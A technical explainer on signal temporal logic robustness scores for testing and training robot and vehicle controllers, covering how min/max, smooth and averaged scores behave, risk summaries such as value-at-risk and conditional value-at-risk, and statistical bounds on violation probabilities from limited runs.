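Under "always", the score comes from the worst moment, so the length of a violation has no effect. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that has to leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. A path that returns to the lane afterwards gets the same score for staying in lane as one that does not, because both stray equally far at their worst point. In a test with 21 hand-made paths, the 11 that turned back towards the lane all had the same score at the later of two planning times.

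"Eventually" has a similar problem because its robustness depends only on the best moment. Mehdipour and colleagues compare signals that must exceed a threshold at some point in a window. A signal that exceeds it by 0.5 throughout the window and one that does so for only a single reading both score 0.5.

A similar effect occurs between rules, where it is called masking or shadowing. The cart's combined score is its lowest rule score, which is 0.1 for clearance. If the cart backed away to 4 m instead of 1.2 m, its score on the recovery rule would rise from 0.3 to 0.7, but the combined score would still be 0.1. *An Algebraic Framework for Quantitative Semantics of Spatio-Temporal Logic with Graph Operators* (Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten agents. Nine meet a rule by 10 and one misses it by 0.01, so the team scores −0.01. Another example in the paper involves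 drones that each need at least three neighbours in radio range. A drone with five neighbours can lose two and still meet this requirement, but it scores no better than a drone with exactly three if the third-best neighbour is equally good in both cases.

Masking under "and" follows from the distance guarantee, although it is often presented as a defect. If one rule would break after a change of 0.1 and another after a change of 0.3, the nearest run that breaks either rule is 0.1 away. Any formula that raises the combined score because of the second rule's larger margin overstates that distance. Testers who want to see improvements in the other rules can report each rule's score separately without losing any information.

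### Probability and harm

Suppose two controllers both stop the cart, on average, 0.1 m outside the clearance limit. Their stopping points follow bell curves with standard deviations of 0.02 m for the first and 0.1 m for the second. The first breaks the rule about three times in ten million runs, and the second in about 16% of runs. A typical run scores 0.1 under either controller, and the score of a single run does not measure this spread.

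A negative robustness value, like a negative signed distance, doesn't measure harm, because harm need not grow in proportion to the violation. Halder and colleagues suggest that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h may be practically equivalent, while exceeding it by 10 km/h is much more serious.

One method sorts violations into bands and compares runs on the most important rule first. In an overtaking example, avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in lane third, so better lane-keeping cannot compensate for a collision. Without the bands, a run with violations of 3.005 on the first rule and 100 on the second would beat one with 3.006 and 2, because the difference of 0.001 on the first rule would decide the comparison. The tester has to choose the bands and the order by judging harm, since a robustness value does not include these judgements.

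### Smooth and averaged scores

Researchers have proposed many replacements for minimum and maximum, mostly to make the score more useful for designing controllers. A common one is the smooth minimum:

smin(z₁, ..., zₙ) = −(1/β) · log(e^(−βz₁) + ... + e^(−βzₙ))

The smooth maximum is −smin(−z₁, ..., −zₙ). A larger β brings the smooth minimum and maximum closer to the exact values. The smooth minimum is at most log(n)/β below the true minimum and never above it, and the smooth maximum errs upwards within the same bound. These errors can change the sign of the score. With β = 10 and 100 readings that are all 0.1 m clear of the limit, the smooth score for "always" is −0.36, although the run passes. More dangerously, if 100 readings are all 0.1 m short of a goal, the smooth score for "eventually" is +0.36, although the run fails.

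A formula can also be designed so that it never overestimates robustness. One way is to replace the maximum with an average of the values weighted by e^(βz), which never exceeds the true maximum. Halder and colleagues need a score of zero or more to prove that the run passed, and they include a smooth score with this property.

Mehdipour and colleagues use averages instead. They first scale all scores to lie between −1 and 1. For "and", if all m scores are positive, the result is

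((1 + η₁) · ... · (1 + ηₘ))^(1/m) − 1

If any score is zero or negative, the result is the sum of the negative scores divided by m. "Always" treats the readings in its window the same way. "Or" and "eventually" reverse the two cases, so the longer a signal meets its condition, the higher its score. The signal that exceeded its threshold throughout the window still scores 0.5, but the one that exceeded it in only one reading out of four scores 0.125.

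This arithmetic-geometric mean keeps the correct sign but loses the distance guarantee. For example, scores of 0.2 and 1 combine to √(1.2 × 2) − 1 = 0.55. In Mehdipour and colleagues' scaling, a change of 0.4 is enough to break the weaker rule, which contradicts their claim that no disturbance up to the size of the score can change the verdict. The combined score also jumps from 0.41 to 0 when the second rule scores 1 and the first goes from barely met to barely broken.

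Averaging can also hide the size of a violation. In an example from Halder and colleagues, a power mean, another kind of average, combines a violation of −100 and a barely satisfied requirement of 0.1 into −50.

### Time robustness

Time robustness measures duration instead of distance. For a single condition at time t, one version is

± the largest τ for which the verdict stays the same from t to t + τ

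with a plus sign if the condition holds and a minus sign if it does not. The usual minimum and maximum rules then combine these values. Take the condition that the cart is at least 1 m from the wall. It fails at 3 seconds, still fails at 4 and holds again at 5, so the value at 3 seconds is −1, and "always at least 1 m away" scores −1. If the cart had stayed too close for another minute, the score would be about −60. A cart that waits at 0.9 m gets the same score as one that waits at 0.1 m, because only the duration matters.

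In a simulated junction, Halder and colleagues used a planner that minimised violations, measured by a time score that looks both forwards and backwards. The car moved aside for an ambulance, left the road and never returned. Their own score adds a weighted duration to the margin of each condition and keeps the standard minimum and maximum. It distinguished between paths that the standard score rated the same, and the car soon returned to its lane. The weight sets how many metres of deviation count as much as one second, so this score also has a problem of mixed units, here between distance and time.

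### Why no formula for "and" has every desirable property

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, asked what an ideal "and" would look like. They listed these properties:

- The sign is correct.
- Equal scores combine to that same score, and the order of the rules does not matter.
- The result has no jumps, and no kinks except where two rules tie for worst.
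- When all scores are equal and not zero, improving any one of them raises the result.
- The result lies between the lowest and the highest score.
- Multiplying every score by the same positive number multiplies the result by that number.

They proved that any formula with all of these properties is non-monotone, which means that improving one rule's score sometimes lowers the result. If A(a, b) is the combined score of two rules, then A(0, 1) must be 0, because the combined score changes sign there. For a small positive ε, A(ε, 1) is at least ε, since the result can't be below the lowest score. Likewise, A(−ε, 1) lies between −ε and 0. The slope is therefore at least 1 to the right of zero and at most 1 to the left. With no kink at zero, it must be exactly 1, so A(−ε, 1) is almost exactly −ε.

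Dividing everything by ε shows that A(−1, 1/ε) is almost exactly −1, so the result approaches −1 as the second rule improves without limit. A(−1, −1) is also −1, and a small improvement in the second rule from there has to raise the result. The result must therefore rise and later fall as the second rule improves.

Their own formula has all the listed properties. Let m be the lowest score, let ν be a positive setting and let rᵢ = (ρᵢ − m)/m. If m is negative, the result is

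m · Σ e^((1+ν)rᵢ) / Σ e^(νrᵢ)

If m is positive, the result is an average of the scores with weights e^(−νrᵢ), and if m is zero, so is the result. With ν = 3, the value they used in their experiments, and the first rule fixed at −1, the combined score is:

| Second rule | −1 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | −1.000 | −0.924 | −0.970 | −0.998 |

The combined score gets worse when the second rule goes from a clear violation (−0.6) to a clear pass (1). This may be tolerable when the score only guides training, but it is a bad property in a score used to rank controllers.

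The next table compares the formulas for "and", treating the inputs as signed distances:

| Formula | 0.2 and 0.25 | 0.2 and 1 | −0.2 and 1 | Correct sign | Distance guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| Smooth minimum, β = 10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.20 | Not near zero | Only for positive scores |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 0.22 | 0.55 | −0.10 | Yes | No |
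| Varnai and Dimarogonas, ν = 3 | 0.22 | 0.20 | −0.20 | Yes | No |

Time robustness also has the correct sign, but its magnitude is a length of time, so it guarantees nothing about distance. The plain minimum is hard to improve on for judging finished runs, and the other formulas are useful mainly for training.

### Training a controller on the score

A learning algorithm improves a controller by finding changes that raise its score. Under the exact minimum, only the worst moment of the worst rule affects the score, so most changes seem to make no difference. A smooth minimum lets other moments and rules affect the score too. With β = 10 and two rules scoring 0.1 and 0.3, the first gets 88% of the weight and the second gets 12%.

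Varnai and Dimarogonas tested their robustness formula on a simulated robot that had to keep visiting two regions. The robot met the requirement 20–25% sooner in training with their formula than with the standard one. But when the algorithm got no guidance towards the solution, the standard formula led to a feasible solution in 84% of 25 attempts, compared with 60% for theirs and 48% for the arithmetic-geometric mean. They suspect that the sudden jumps in the mean caused its poor results.

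A larger experiment is more encouraging. In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*, Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for drones and a robot arm on a smooth score, then judged them by exact robustness on 1,000 starting conditions not used in training. In one task, a drone has to stay in one region for 0.6 seconds to unlock a second, enter the second within 2 seconds and return home before the 10-second run ends. The drone succeeded in 87.67% of runs after training on the smooth score, compared with 45.17% after the same training method with a hand-tuned style of reward that an AI coding tool had helped to design. Results varied widely between the six training attempts in each group, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

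Zheng and colleagues trained 64 controllers at once. The controllers shared information about improvements while the method pushed them towards different behaviour. The smooth score was not enough by itself, since a single controller had a 0% success rate on the unlocking task.

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) argues against maximising average robustness, because a controller can earn a high average from very high scores in a few runs while often breaking the rule. Suppose one controller scores 0.1 in every run, and another scores 2 in half its runs and −0.5 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.75, but breaks the rule in 50% of its runs.

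The same trade can happen within a run if the score averages over time. On the clearance rule, the cart's recorded run has an average margin of 1.62 m. A cart that touches the wall at 3 seconds and then moves away quickly, with readings of 5, 3, 1, 0, 1 and 4 m, has an average margin of 1.93 m, so training on that average would favour the run with the collision.

Robustness has another drawback as a reward, because it depends on the whole run. For example, the position of a cart at 0.8 m is not enough to tell whether it is about to break its recovery rule, because that depends on how long ago it first came too close. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the current state contains everything relevant. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks which obligations are open and for how long, and add its memory to the state. They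 design the reward to increase the probability of meeting the formula, with some allowance for disturbances, and use average robustness for evaluation instead. In their simulations, the resulting controllers satisfied the formula more often than controllers trained on robustness and had higher robustness.

A controller that scores well throughout training can still break the rule later. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, explain that training may settle on a mediocre solution, or the controller may meet a starting condition it has not seen before. They build control barrier functions from the formula and enforce them as constraints during training and use. Their training score also includes how close these constraints come to conflicting with the motors' limits, because a constraint the machine cannot obey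 offers no protection.

Errors in a training score are harder to see when testers use the same score to judge the finished controller, because training pushes the controller towards whatever the score rewards, including its mistakes. With the smooth "eventually" score at β = 10, a cart that hovers 0.1 m short of its goal for 100 readings scores +0.36. A cart that passes 0.1 m beyond the goal line for one reading, and is far from it the rest of the time, scores only about 0.1. Training on this score would therefore push the controller towards hovering short of the goal. The exact score for the hovering cart is −0.1, so a tester who uses the exact rules will notice the failure at once.

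Exact scoring does not help if the formula has a gap. A controller trained on the cart's recovery rule can learn to exploit the gap described earlier by touching 0.9 m and turning straight back towards the wall, and it would pass under both the smooth score and the exact one. The judging formula should therefore contain requirements that the training formula lacks, preferably written by someone who did not design the training. For the same reason, the judging runs should use starting conditions that were not used to train the controllers or choose among them.

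## Summarising scores over many runs

Robustness varies from run to run, so testers summarise the scores from many runs in a few numbers. Five summaries are common: the share of runs that satisfy the rule, the mean score, the worst score, the value-at-risk and the conditional value-at-risk. Different summaries can rank the same two controllers differently.

### Two controllers with the same mean

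Suppose controller A scores 0.5 in every run. Controller B scores 0.6 in 98% of runs and −4.4 in the other 2%. B's mean is 0.98 × 0.6 − 0.02 × 4.4 = 0.5, the same as A's, because its slightly better scores in ordinary runs cancel out its rare, severe violations.

The share of runs that satisfy the requirement distinguishes the two controllers, at 100% for A and 98% for B, but it doesn't measure how large the violations are. A third controller, C, might score 0.6 in 97% of runs and violate the requirement by 0.01 in the other 3%. C is worse than B by this measure, although B's violations are 440 times as large.

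The worst score reflects the size of a violation, but it depends heavily on the number of runs. B has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 runs without a failure, in which case its worst score is 0.6, better than A's. Adding runs can lower the worst score but never raise it, so worst scores are comparable only between controllers tested over the same number of runs.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

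The last two summaries come from finance, where they describe losses. The tester therefore changes the sign of the robustness score to get a loss:

Z = −ρ

A larger Z means more risk, and a positive Z means a violation. The value-at-risk at level β is the smallest number that the loss stays within with probability at least β:

VaR_β(Z) = min{ z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ β }

At level 0.9 this is −0.5 for A. For B it is −0.6, because 98% of B's runs have exactly that loss. By this measure B is the safer controller.

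The conditional value-at-risk at level β is the average loss over the worst fraction 1 − β of runs. At level 0.9, the worst 10% of B's runs are the 2% with a loss of 4.4 and another 8% with a loss of −0.6, so B's conditional value-at-risk is (0.02 × 4.4 − 0.08 × 0.6)/0.1 = 0.4. For A it is still −0.5, so B scores worse than A on this measure.

| Summary | A | B | Better controller |
|---|---|---|---|
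| Share of runs satisfied | 100% | 98% | A |
| Mean score | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| Worst score, if B fails at least once | 0.5 | −4.4 | A |
| Value-at-risk, level 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.6 | B |
| Conditional value-at-risk, level 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 | A |

The formal definition of the conditional value-at-risk is

CVaR_β(Z) = min over z of { z + E[max(Z − z, 0)]/(1 − β) }

where E is the average over runs. For B, the minimum is at z = −0.6 and equals −0.6 + 0.02 × 5/0.1 = 0.4. Many descriptions use a shortcut, the average of all losses at or above the value-at-risk. The shortcut is correct when losses vary continuously, but every one of B's losses is at or above −0.6, so it would give B's ordinary mean loss of −0.5 and hide the failures. Ties like these are common when a formula contains a yes/no signal.

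Conditional value-at-risk can be negative even when some runs break the rule. Controller C breaks the rule in 3% of runs, but its conditional value-at-risk at level 0.9 is −0.42 because its violations are very small and the other runs in the tail pass by a wide margin.

The value-at-risk uses only the order of the scores. *Qualitative Multi-Armed Bandits* (Szörényi, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2015) uses the same kind of quantity because it also suits ratings such as mild, moderate and severe pain, which can't be meaningfully averaged. The conditional value-at-risk is an average, so it treats a violation of 4 m as four times as bad as a violation of 1 m. If that is wrong, the tester can first convert each loss into a cost. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) allows any cost that rises with the loss. This conversion can reverse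 a ranking by conditional value-at-risk but not one by value-at-risk.

They also prove that a risk calculated from robustness is never lower than one calculated from the true distance to the nearest violating run, because robustness never exceeds that distance. The proof covers every summary that cannot fall when all losses rise, including the mean and both risk measures. The variance does not meet this condition. For example, it is zero for a cart that breaks its clearance rule by the same amount in every run.

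### Choosing the level

A's value is −0.5 at every level under both measures. B's values depend on the level:

| Level | Value-at-risk of B | Conditional value-at-risk of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.98 | −0.6 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The value-at-risk at level β is unaffected by failures that occur in fewer than 1 − β of runs, however bad they are. If one collision in a thousand runs is too many, a level of 0.9 is too low, and the level has to be above 0.999. The conditional value-at-risk ranks A ahead of B at every level above zero, but at low levels it averages the failures with many ordinary runs, and below about 0.83 B's value is negative.

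If the value-at-risk is negative at level β, at least a fraction β of runs satisfy the rule. Lindemann and colleagues also interpret its size in their paper on the hospital robot, where a value-at-risk of −1 at level 0.95 means that the robustness exceeds 1 with probability 0.95.

In the later paper, Lindemann and colleagues made the positions of that robot's two forbidden regions uncertain and drew 15,000 versions of the scene. The table shows upper bounds on the value-at-risk of four of the paths, with 99% confidence:

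| Path | Score with known positions | Value-at-risk, level 0.9 | Value-at-risk, level 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.08 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| 6 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Paths 4 and 6 look identical at level 0.9, but path 6 is clearly safer at level 0.975. The ranking of Cleaveland and colleagues' racing-car controllers also depended on the level, with one controller doing well at low levels but falling behind others as the level rose.

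The tester should therefore choose the level based on the failure rate they are prepared to accept, and do so before comparing controllers. A tester who chooses it afterwards can make B look better than A by reporting the value-at-risk at 0.95.

### SAFE-SMART: the same controller before and after retraining

Sanano, An and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-SMART*, used three of these summaries to guide the retraining of a learned controller. It drove a car in the video game Mario Kart under three rules: stay below a speed limit, return to the track within 60 time steps of leaving it, and finish a lap within 1,100 time steps. After scoring 100 runs, they raised the training penalty for leaving the track, added one for speeding and relaxed the one for slow laps. Then they scored 100 runs of the retrained controller:

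| Rule | Runs satisfied | Total of all scores | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 30% → 83% | −13 → 1,008 | −12 → −10 |
| Stay on track | 8% → 99% | −1,740 → 80 | −19 → −19 |
| Timed lap | 86% → 100% | 86 → 100 | 0 → 1 |

Sanano and colleagues present the total score as a measure of average performance, but the total also depends on the number of runs. Dividing it by the 100 runs gives the mean. For the speed limit, the mean rose from −0.13 to 10.08, but the worst score hardly changed and 17 runs still broke the rule.

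On the track rule, retraining seems to have made failures rare, but the worst score stayed at −19. The score almost certainly had only two possible values, 1 for a pass and −19 for a failure, which came from numerical codes for the type of surface. These values match the totals exactly, since 8 passes and 92 failures add up to −1,740, and 99 passes and one failure add up to 80. If the score had only these two values, a worst score of −19 means only that at least one run failed. To find out whether the remaining failure was mild, a tester would need a score based on how far the car strayed or how long it stayed off the track.

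With those two values, the retrained controller has a value-at-risk of −1 at level 0.9, which looks safe. Its conditional value-at-risk is (19 − 9 × 1)/10 = 1, because the worst 10% of runs contains one failure and nine passes, and the failure outweighs the passes.

The lap rule used a yes/no signal, with 1 for a finished lap and 0 for an unfinished one. The totals of 86 and 100 therefore count successes and give the same information as the percentages. An unfinished lap should also have a negative score, since zero is inconclusive under the usual scoring rules.

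In a second simulation, a small wheeled robot had to move away promptly whenever it came close to an obstacle. Retraining raised the share of runs that met this requirement from 45% to 67%, but the worst score stayed at −0.23. Because the score came from a measured distance, this is better evidence that failures became rarer without the worst one becoming milder.

All the driving runs started from the same conditions on the same track and differed only in the controller's random choices. The improvement is large and clear for that setting. Sanano and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit rules that are rarely or never broken in the recorded runs.

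### An upper bound on the value-at-risk

These summaries are estimates when calculated from a sample of runs, and a lucky sample makes a controller look safer than it is. An upper confidence bound corrects for this. The bound assumes that the runs are independent draws from the test distribution. Replaying a few starting states many times breaks this assumption, and so does choosing new runs because they resemble earlier failures.

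Let F(z) be the true probability that the loss is at most z, and F̂(z) the share of N runs in which it was. A standard inequality limits how far apart the two can be:

P(the largest gap between F and F̂ exceeds c) ≤ 2e^(−2Nc²)

Setting the right side equal to δ, the accepted chance of error, gives

c = √( ln(2/δ)/(2N) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true value-at-risk at level β is then no higher than the sample value-at-risk at level β + c. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Lindemann and colleagues use this bound and assume that the losses have a continuous distribution. Szörényi and colleagues justify the same step without that assumption, so the bound also works for scores with ties.

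Cleaveland and colleagues use a larger correction, which they take from Szörényi and colleagues:

c = √( ln(π²N²/(3δ))/(2N) )

This version holds for every sample size at once. It divides the allowed error δ among all values of N in shares of 6/(π²N²), which add up to 1. A tester may therefore check the results after each run and stop at any time. The smaller correction is valid only if the tester fixed the number of runs in advance.

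For level 0.9 and 95% confidence, the tester has to read off the sample value-at-risk at these levels:

| Runs | Number of runs fixed in advance | Stopping allowed at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.978 | 1.061 |
| 50,000 | 0.906 | 0.916 |

With 300 runs, the bound of Cleaveland and colleagues requires a sample at level 1.061, and no such sample exists. The bound is then just the largest possible loss, which the tester knew before the test. It first becomes useful at about 890 runs. With 50,000 runs it is tight, giving the loss that 91.6% of the sampled runs stayed within, instead of 90%. Cleaveland and colleagues report finite and differing values for an underwater vehicle after 300 runs per controller, at the same level and confidence, but those values can't come from the bound as printed.

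The smaller correction works with 300 runs, but with little margin. The bound is the seventh-highest loss in the sample, and controller B fails six times in 300 runs on average. If it fails six times or fewer, the bound is −0.6. If it fails seven times or more, which happens in about 39% of such tests, the bound is 4.4.

Higher levels need far more data. Even with the smaller correction, the bound needs at least 185 runs at level 0.9 and about 18,400 at level 0.99. Exact binomial bounds, covered in the next section, need far fewer. One advantage of the present method is that a single sample gives bounds that are valid for all levels together. This guarantee does not extend to several controllers, so a tester who wants 95% confidence in the bounds for all six controllers together should divide δ by six. With 50,000 runs of each controller, that raises the smaller correction only from 0.006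 to 0.007.

### An upper bound on the conditional value-at-risk

Averages are harder to bound, because a failure too rare to appear in the sample could still be bad enough to change the average. The tester therefore needs a cap b, a number that the loss can never exceed. Cleaveland and colleagues take their bound from Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*. Sort the losses from lowest to highest as Z₁, ..., Z_N and set Z_(N+1) = b. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

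CVaR_β(Z) ≤ b − 1/(1 − β) · Σ (Z_(i+1) − Z_i) · max{ i/N − c − β, 0 }

where the sum runs from i = 1 to N, c = √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), and δ is at most 0.5.

The formula amounts to a pessimistic average. It replaces the best share c of the runs with runs that have the worst possible loss b, then averages the worst 1 − β of the resulting set. If c is greater than 1 − β, the average is b.

Suppose no run of A or B can have a loss above 5, and B fails in exactly 2% of the sampled runs. At level 0.9 and 95% confidence, the bounds are:

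| Controller | True value | Bound, 300 runs | Bound, 50,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 3.39 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.4 | 4.36 | 0.71 |

300 runs are too few for the bound to show that a controller is safe, even if it never fails. About 18,100 runs are enough to bring A's bound below zero. If the cap were 1 instead of 5, about 1,350 would be enough.

Lindemann and colleagues use a different upper bound, which also needs the lowest possible loss, a. They add (b − a) · √(5 ln(3/δ)/(N(1 − β))) to the sample's conditional value-at-risk. For path 6 of the hospital robot at level 0.975, this bound and the matching lower bound put the conditional value-at-risk between −0.56 and −0.04. The loss on that path can't fall below −0.25, so more than half of this range is impossible. For the value-at-risk, the upper and lower bounds agree to three decimal places.

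A natural cap on the loss is best. The cart never needs more than 4 m to stop, so its stopping-distance margin can't be lower than −4 m before contact, and its loss can't exceed 4. Where no natural cap exists, Lindemann and colleagues clip the scores, replacing every value beyond a chosen limit with that limit. Clipping can remove the severity that the measure is supposed to capture, although they consider it harmless in most applications because a run at the lower limit already breaks the rule. For example, clipping B's scores at −0.5, the limit they used for the hospital robot, lowers B's conditional value-at-risk at level 0.9 from 0.4 to −0.38.

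*Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* originally stated that its upper bound does not depend on the cap, the highest possible loss. Thomas (2020) corrects this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, stating that the bound depends on the cap but not on the lowest possible loss. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) replaces the cap with assumptions about how quickly large losses become rare, which are hard to justify for a learned controller with unknown failure modes.

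### Two conventions for the tail

In this section, level 0.9 means the worst 10% of runs. Some papers give the size of the tail instead, which makes the same measure level 0.1. Thomas and Learned-Miller use this convention, as does *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025).

Cleaveland and colleagues appear to mix the two. They define the conditional value-at-risk with β = 0.9 for the worst 10%, but their printed bound uses β where the original uses the size of the tail. The formula above corrects this. Theirs has 1/β in place of 1/(1 − β), and 1 − β in place of β inside the maximum, so at β = 0.9 it bounds the average over the worst 90% of runs. For B with 50,000 runs, it gives −0.45, which makes B appear safe although its true value is 0.4. The error may be only in the printed formula, because their reported conditional values are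 all higher than the matching values-at-risk, as expected for the worst 10%.

Software can contain the same mix-up. A quick check is to enter 98 scores of 0.6 and two of −4.4 and ask for the conditional value-at-risk at level 0.9, without a confidence correction. The answer should be 0.4. If it is −0.49, the software is averaging the worst 90% of runs.

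## Bounding the probability of a violation from a limited number of runs

A controller that breaks its requirement in 1% of runs has a 61% chance of completing 50 runs without a violation. A tester who sees no violations therefore can't conclude that the violation probability is zero, but can calculate how high it could plausibly be.

### When every run is safe

Let p be the violation probability, and suppose the runs are independent draws from the test distribution. The chance that all n runs are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

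(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true probability of a violation were higher than the bound, fewer than 5% of tests of n runs would end without a violation. The bound is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Safe runs, no violations | 95% upper bound on the violation probability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| About 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

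*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the first two figures, and tests of 20 or 50 runs are common on real robots. Three million five-second runs would take one cart almost six months, although more efficient sampling can reduce the number of runs needed. Lowering the confidence level helps very little. A table in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) shows that the bound after 300 safe runs is still 0.8% at 90% confidence.

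### When some runs fail

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the same argument to a test with k violations. It is the value of p at which a result at least this good, meaning k or fewer violations, has a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, with the sum from j = 0 to k

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. With k = 0, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains, which gives the zero-failure bound. The solution to the equation is the 95% quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which most statistics software can compute.

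The bound is valid for every number of runs and every true probability p. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves this for the matching lower bound on reliability, and the same argument works here. The bound rises with the number of violations, k, so it is too low only when k is at or below some cutoff. At the cutoff, the bound is still below p, so by the definition of the bound, the chance of seeing that few violations is less than 5%. The actual error rate is usually well below 5% because k can only be a whole number. For a controller that commits a violation in 2% of runs, a 300-run test gives too low a bound only if there are zero or one violations, which happens in 1.7% of tests.

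Two other formulas are common. Hoeffding's inequality adds a fixed amount to the observed share of violations:

p ≤ k/n + √( ln(1/0.05)/(2n) )

The normal approximation treats the observed share as if it followed a bell curve. For 300 runs, the three methods give:

| Violations in 300 runs | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 7.1% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.57% | 7.4% | 0.88% |
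| 3 | 2.56% | 8.1% | 1.94% |
| 6 | 3.91% | 9.1% | 3.33% |

Hoeffding's bound is valid but loose because it allows for results that vary as much as coin tosses, while the results of a controller that rarely fails vary far less. Lowering the upper bound on the violation probability to 1% takes about 15,000 safe runs with Hoeffding, compared with 299 with Clopper–Pearson. But Hoeffding's bound also works for averages of quantities such as reward, as long as they have known limits.

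The normal approximation is unsafe for violation probabilities near zero because it estimates the spread from the violations in the sample. With no violations, the estimated spread is zero, and so is the bound. A controller that fails in 0.5% of runs has a 22% chance of completing 300 runs safely, so the bound is wrong in 22% of such tests instead of the intended 5%. *Physical AI* recommends either Clopper–Pearson or the Wilson interval, a corrected form of the normal approximation. The Wilson bound is much better but can still be slightly too low. After 300 safe runs, the one-sided Wilson bound is 0.89%, so it is wrong in 6.6% of 300-run tests of a controller that fails in 0.9% of runs.

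A controller can fail some runs and still pass a test that is long enough. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many runs it takes to show, with 90% confidence, that a controller fails in no more than 5% of runs. The test needs 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail, 132 if three fail and 2,275 if 100 fail. In the last case the observed failure rate is 4.4%, and the test has to be longer the closer this rate is to the 5% limit.

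### What the confidence level means

The 95% means that if testers repeated the whole test many times with new runs, the bound would be at or above the true violation probability in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The 95% confidence level describes how often the method gives a correct bound across many tests, not the chance that a particular controller is safe. Suppose a company tests 1,000 controllers, each with a 1% probability of a violation in any run. About 49 of them will complete 300 runs without a violation and receive a bound of 0.99%, which is slightly too low. The method is then wrong in fewer than 5% of tests, as 95% confidence requires, but it is wrong for every controller that completed its runs without a violation. To state the chance that a given controller is safe, the tester also needs a prior estimate of how common unsafe controllers are.

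### A bound from the worst score

The same argument works when each run has a robustness score instead of only a safe or unsafe result. If the worst of 300 runs scores r, then with 95% confidence a new run has at most a 1% chance of scoring below r. This is because the chance that all 300 runs miss the lowest-scoring 1% of possible runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If at least one run falls in that lowest 1%, no more than 1% of possible runs can score below r.

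If the cart's worst score on its clearance rule is 0.1, at least 99% of new runs should keep it at least 0.5 m from the wall. A count of violations could not show this, because runs scoring 0.1 and 0.001 both count simply as non-violations. The 99% statement also holds when the worst score, r, is negative, but the tester then still needs the Clopper–Pearson bound to put an upper limit on the share of runs that break the rule.

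Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, state that, for any STL formula, if the worst score in N runs is r, then at least a share 1 − ε of new runs will score r or more, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. They use this result to improve a controller while keeping it safe. First, they add random changes to the controller's commands and increase the allowed size of these changes as long as the worst run still satisfies the formula. Then they train a second controller to choose changes within that range that improve the robot's performance. Finally, they repeat the test on the trained controller, because its changes are no longer random.

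The result also applies to runs other than the worst, which gives a much tighter bound on the value-at-risk than those described earlier. With 300 runs, the 22nd-highest loss is a 95% upper bound on the value-at-risk at level 0.9. The earlier method had to use the seventh-highest, so controller B's failures often set the bound. They would almost never set the new bound, because B would have to fail at least 22 times in 300 runs. The minimum number of runs also falls, from 185 to 29 at level 0.9 and from about 18,400 to 299 at level 0.99. However, the tester has to choose one level in advance.

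### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a slightly different guarantee, which covers only the next run. It assumes that the test runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. Runs drawn independently from one test distribution meet this condition.

If a tester has 300 test runs and adds one new run, each of the 301 is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new run scores below all the others with a probability of at most 1/301, or 0.33%. More generally, to find a threshold that the next loss has a 1 − ε probability of staying within, the tester sorts the losses from n test runs from lowest to highest and picks the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

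This 0.33% is a third of the 0.99% above, although both come from the same 300 runs. The true share of runs that score below the worst test run varies from one test to another, because some tests include a very bad run and others don't. This share averages 0.33% over all possible tests and exceeds 0.99% in 5% of them. The conformal guarantee uses the average, which is appropriate for a single new run. A company that will make 100,000 runs with one controller needs the confidence bound, because the share from its one test applies to all of those runs.

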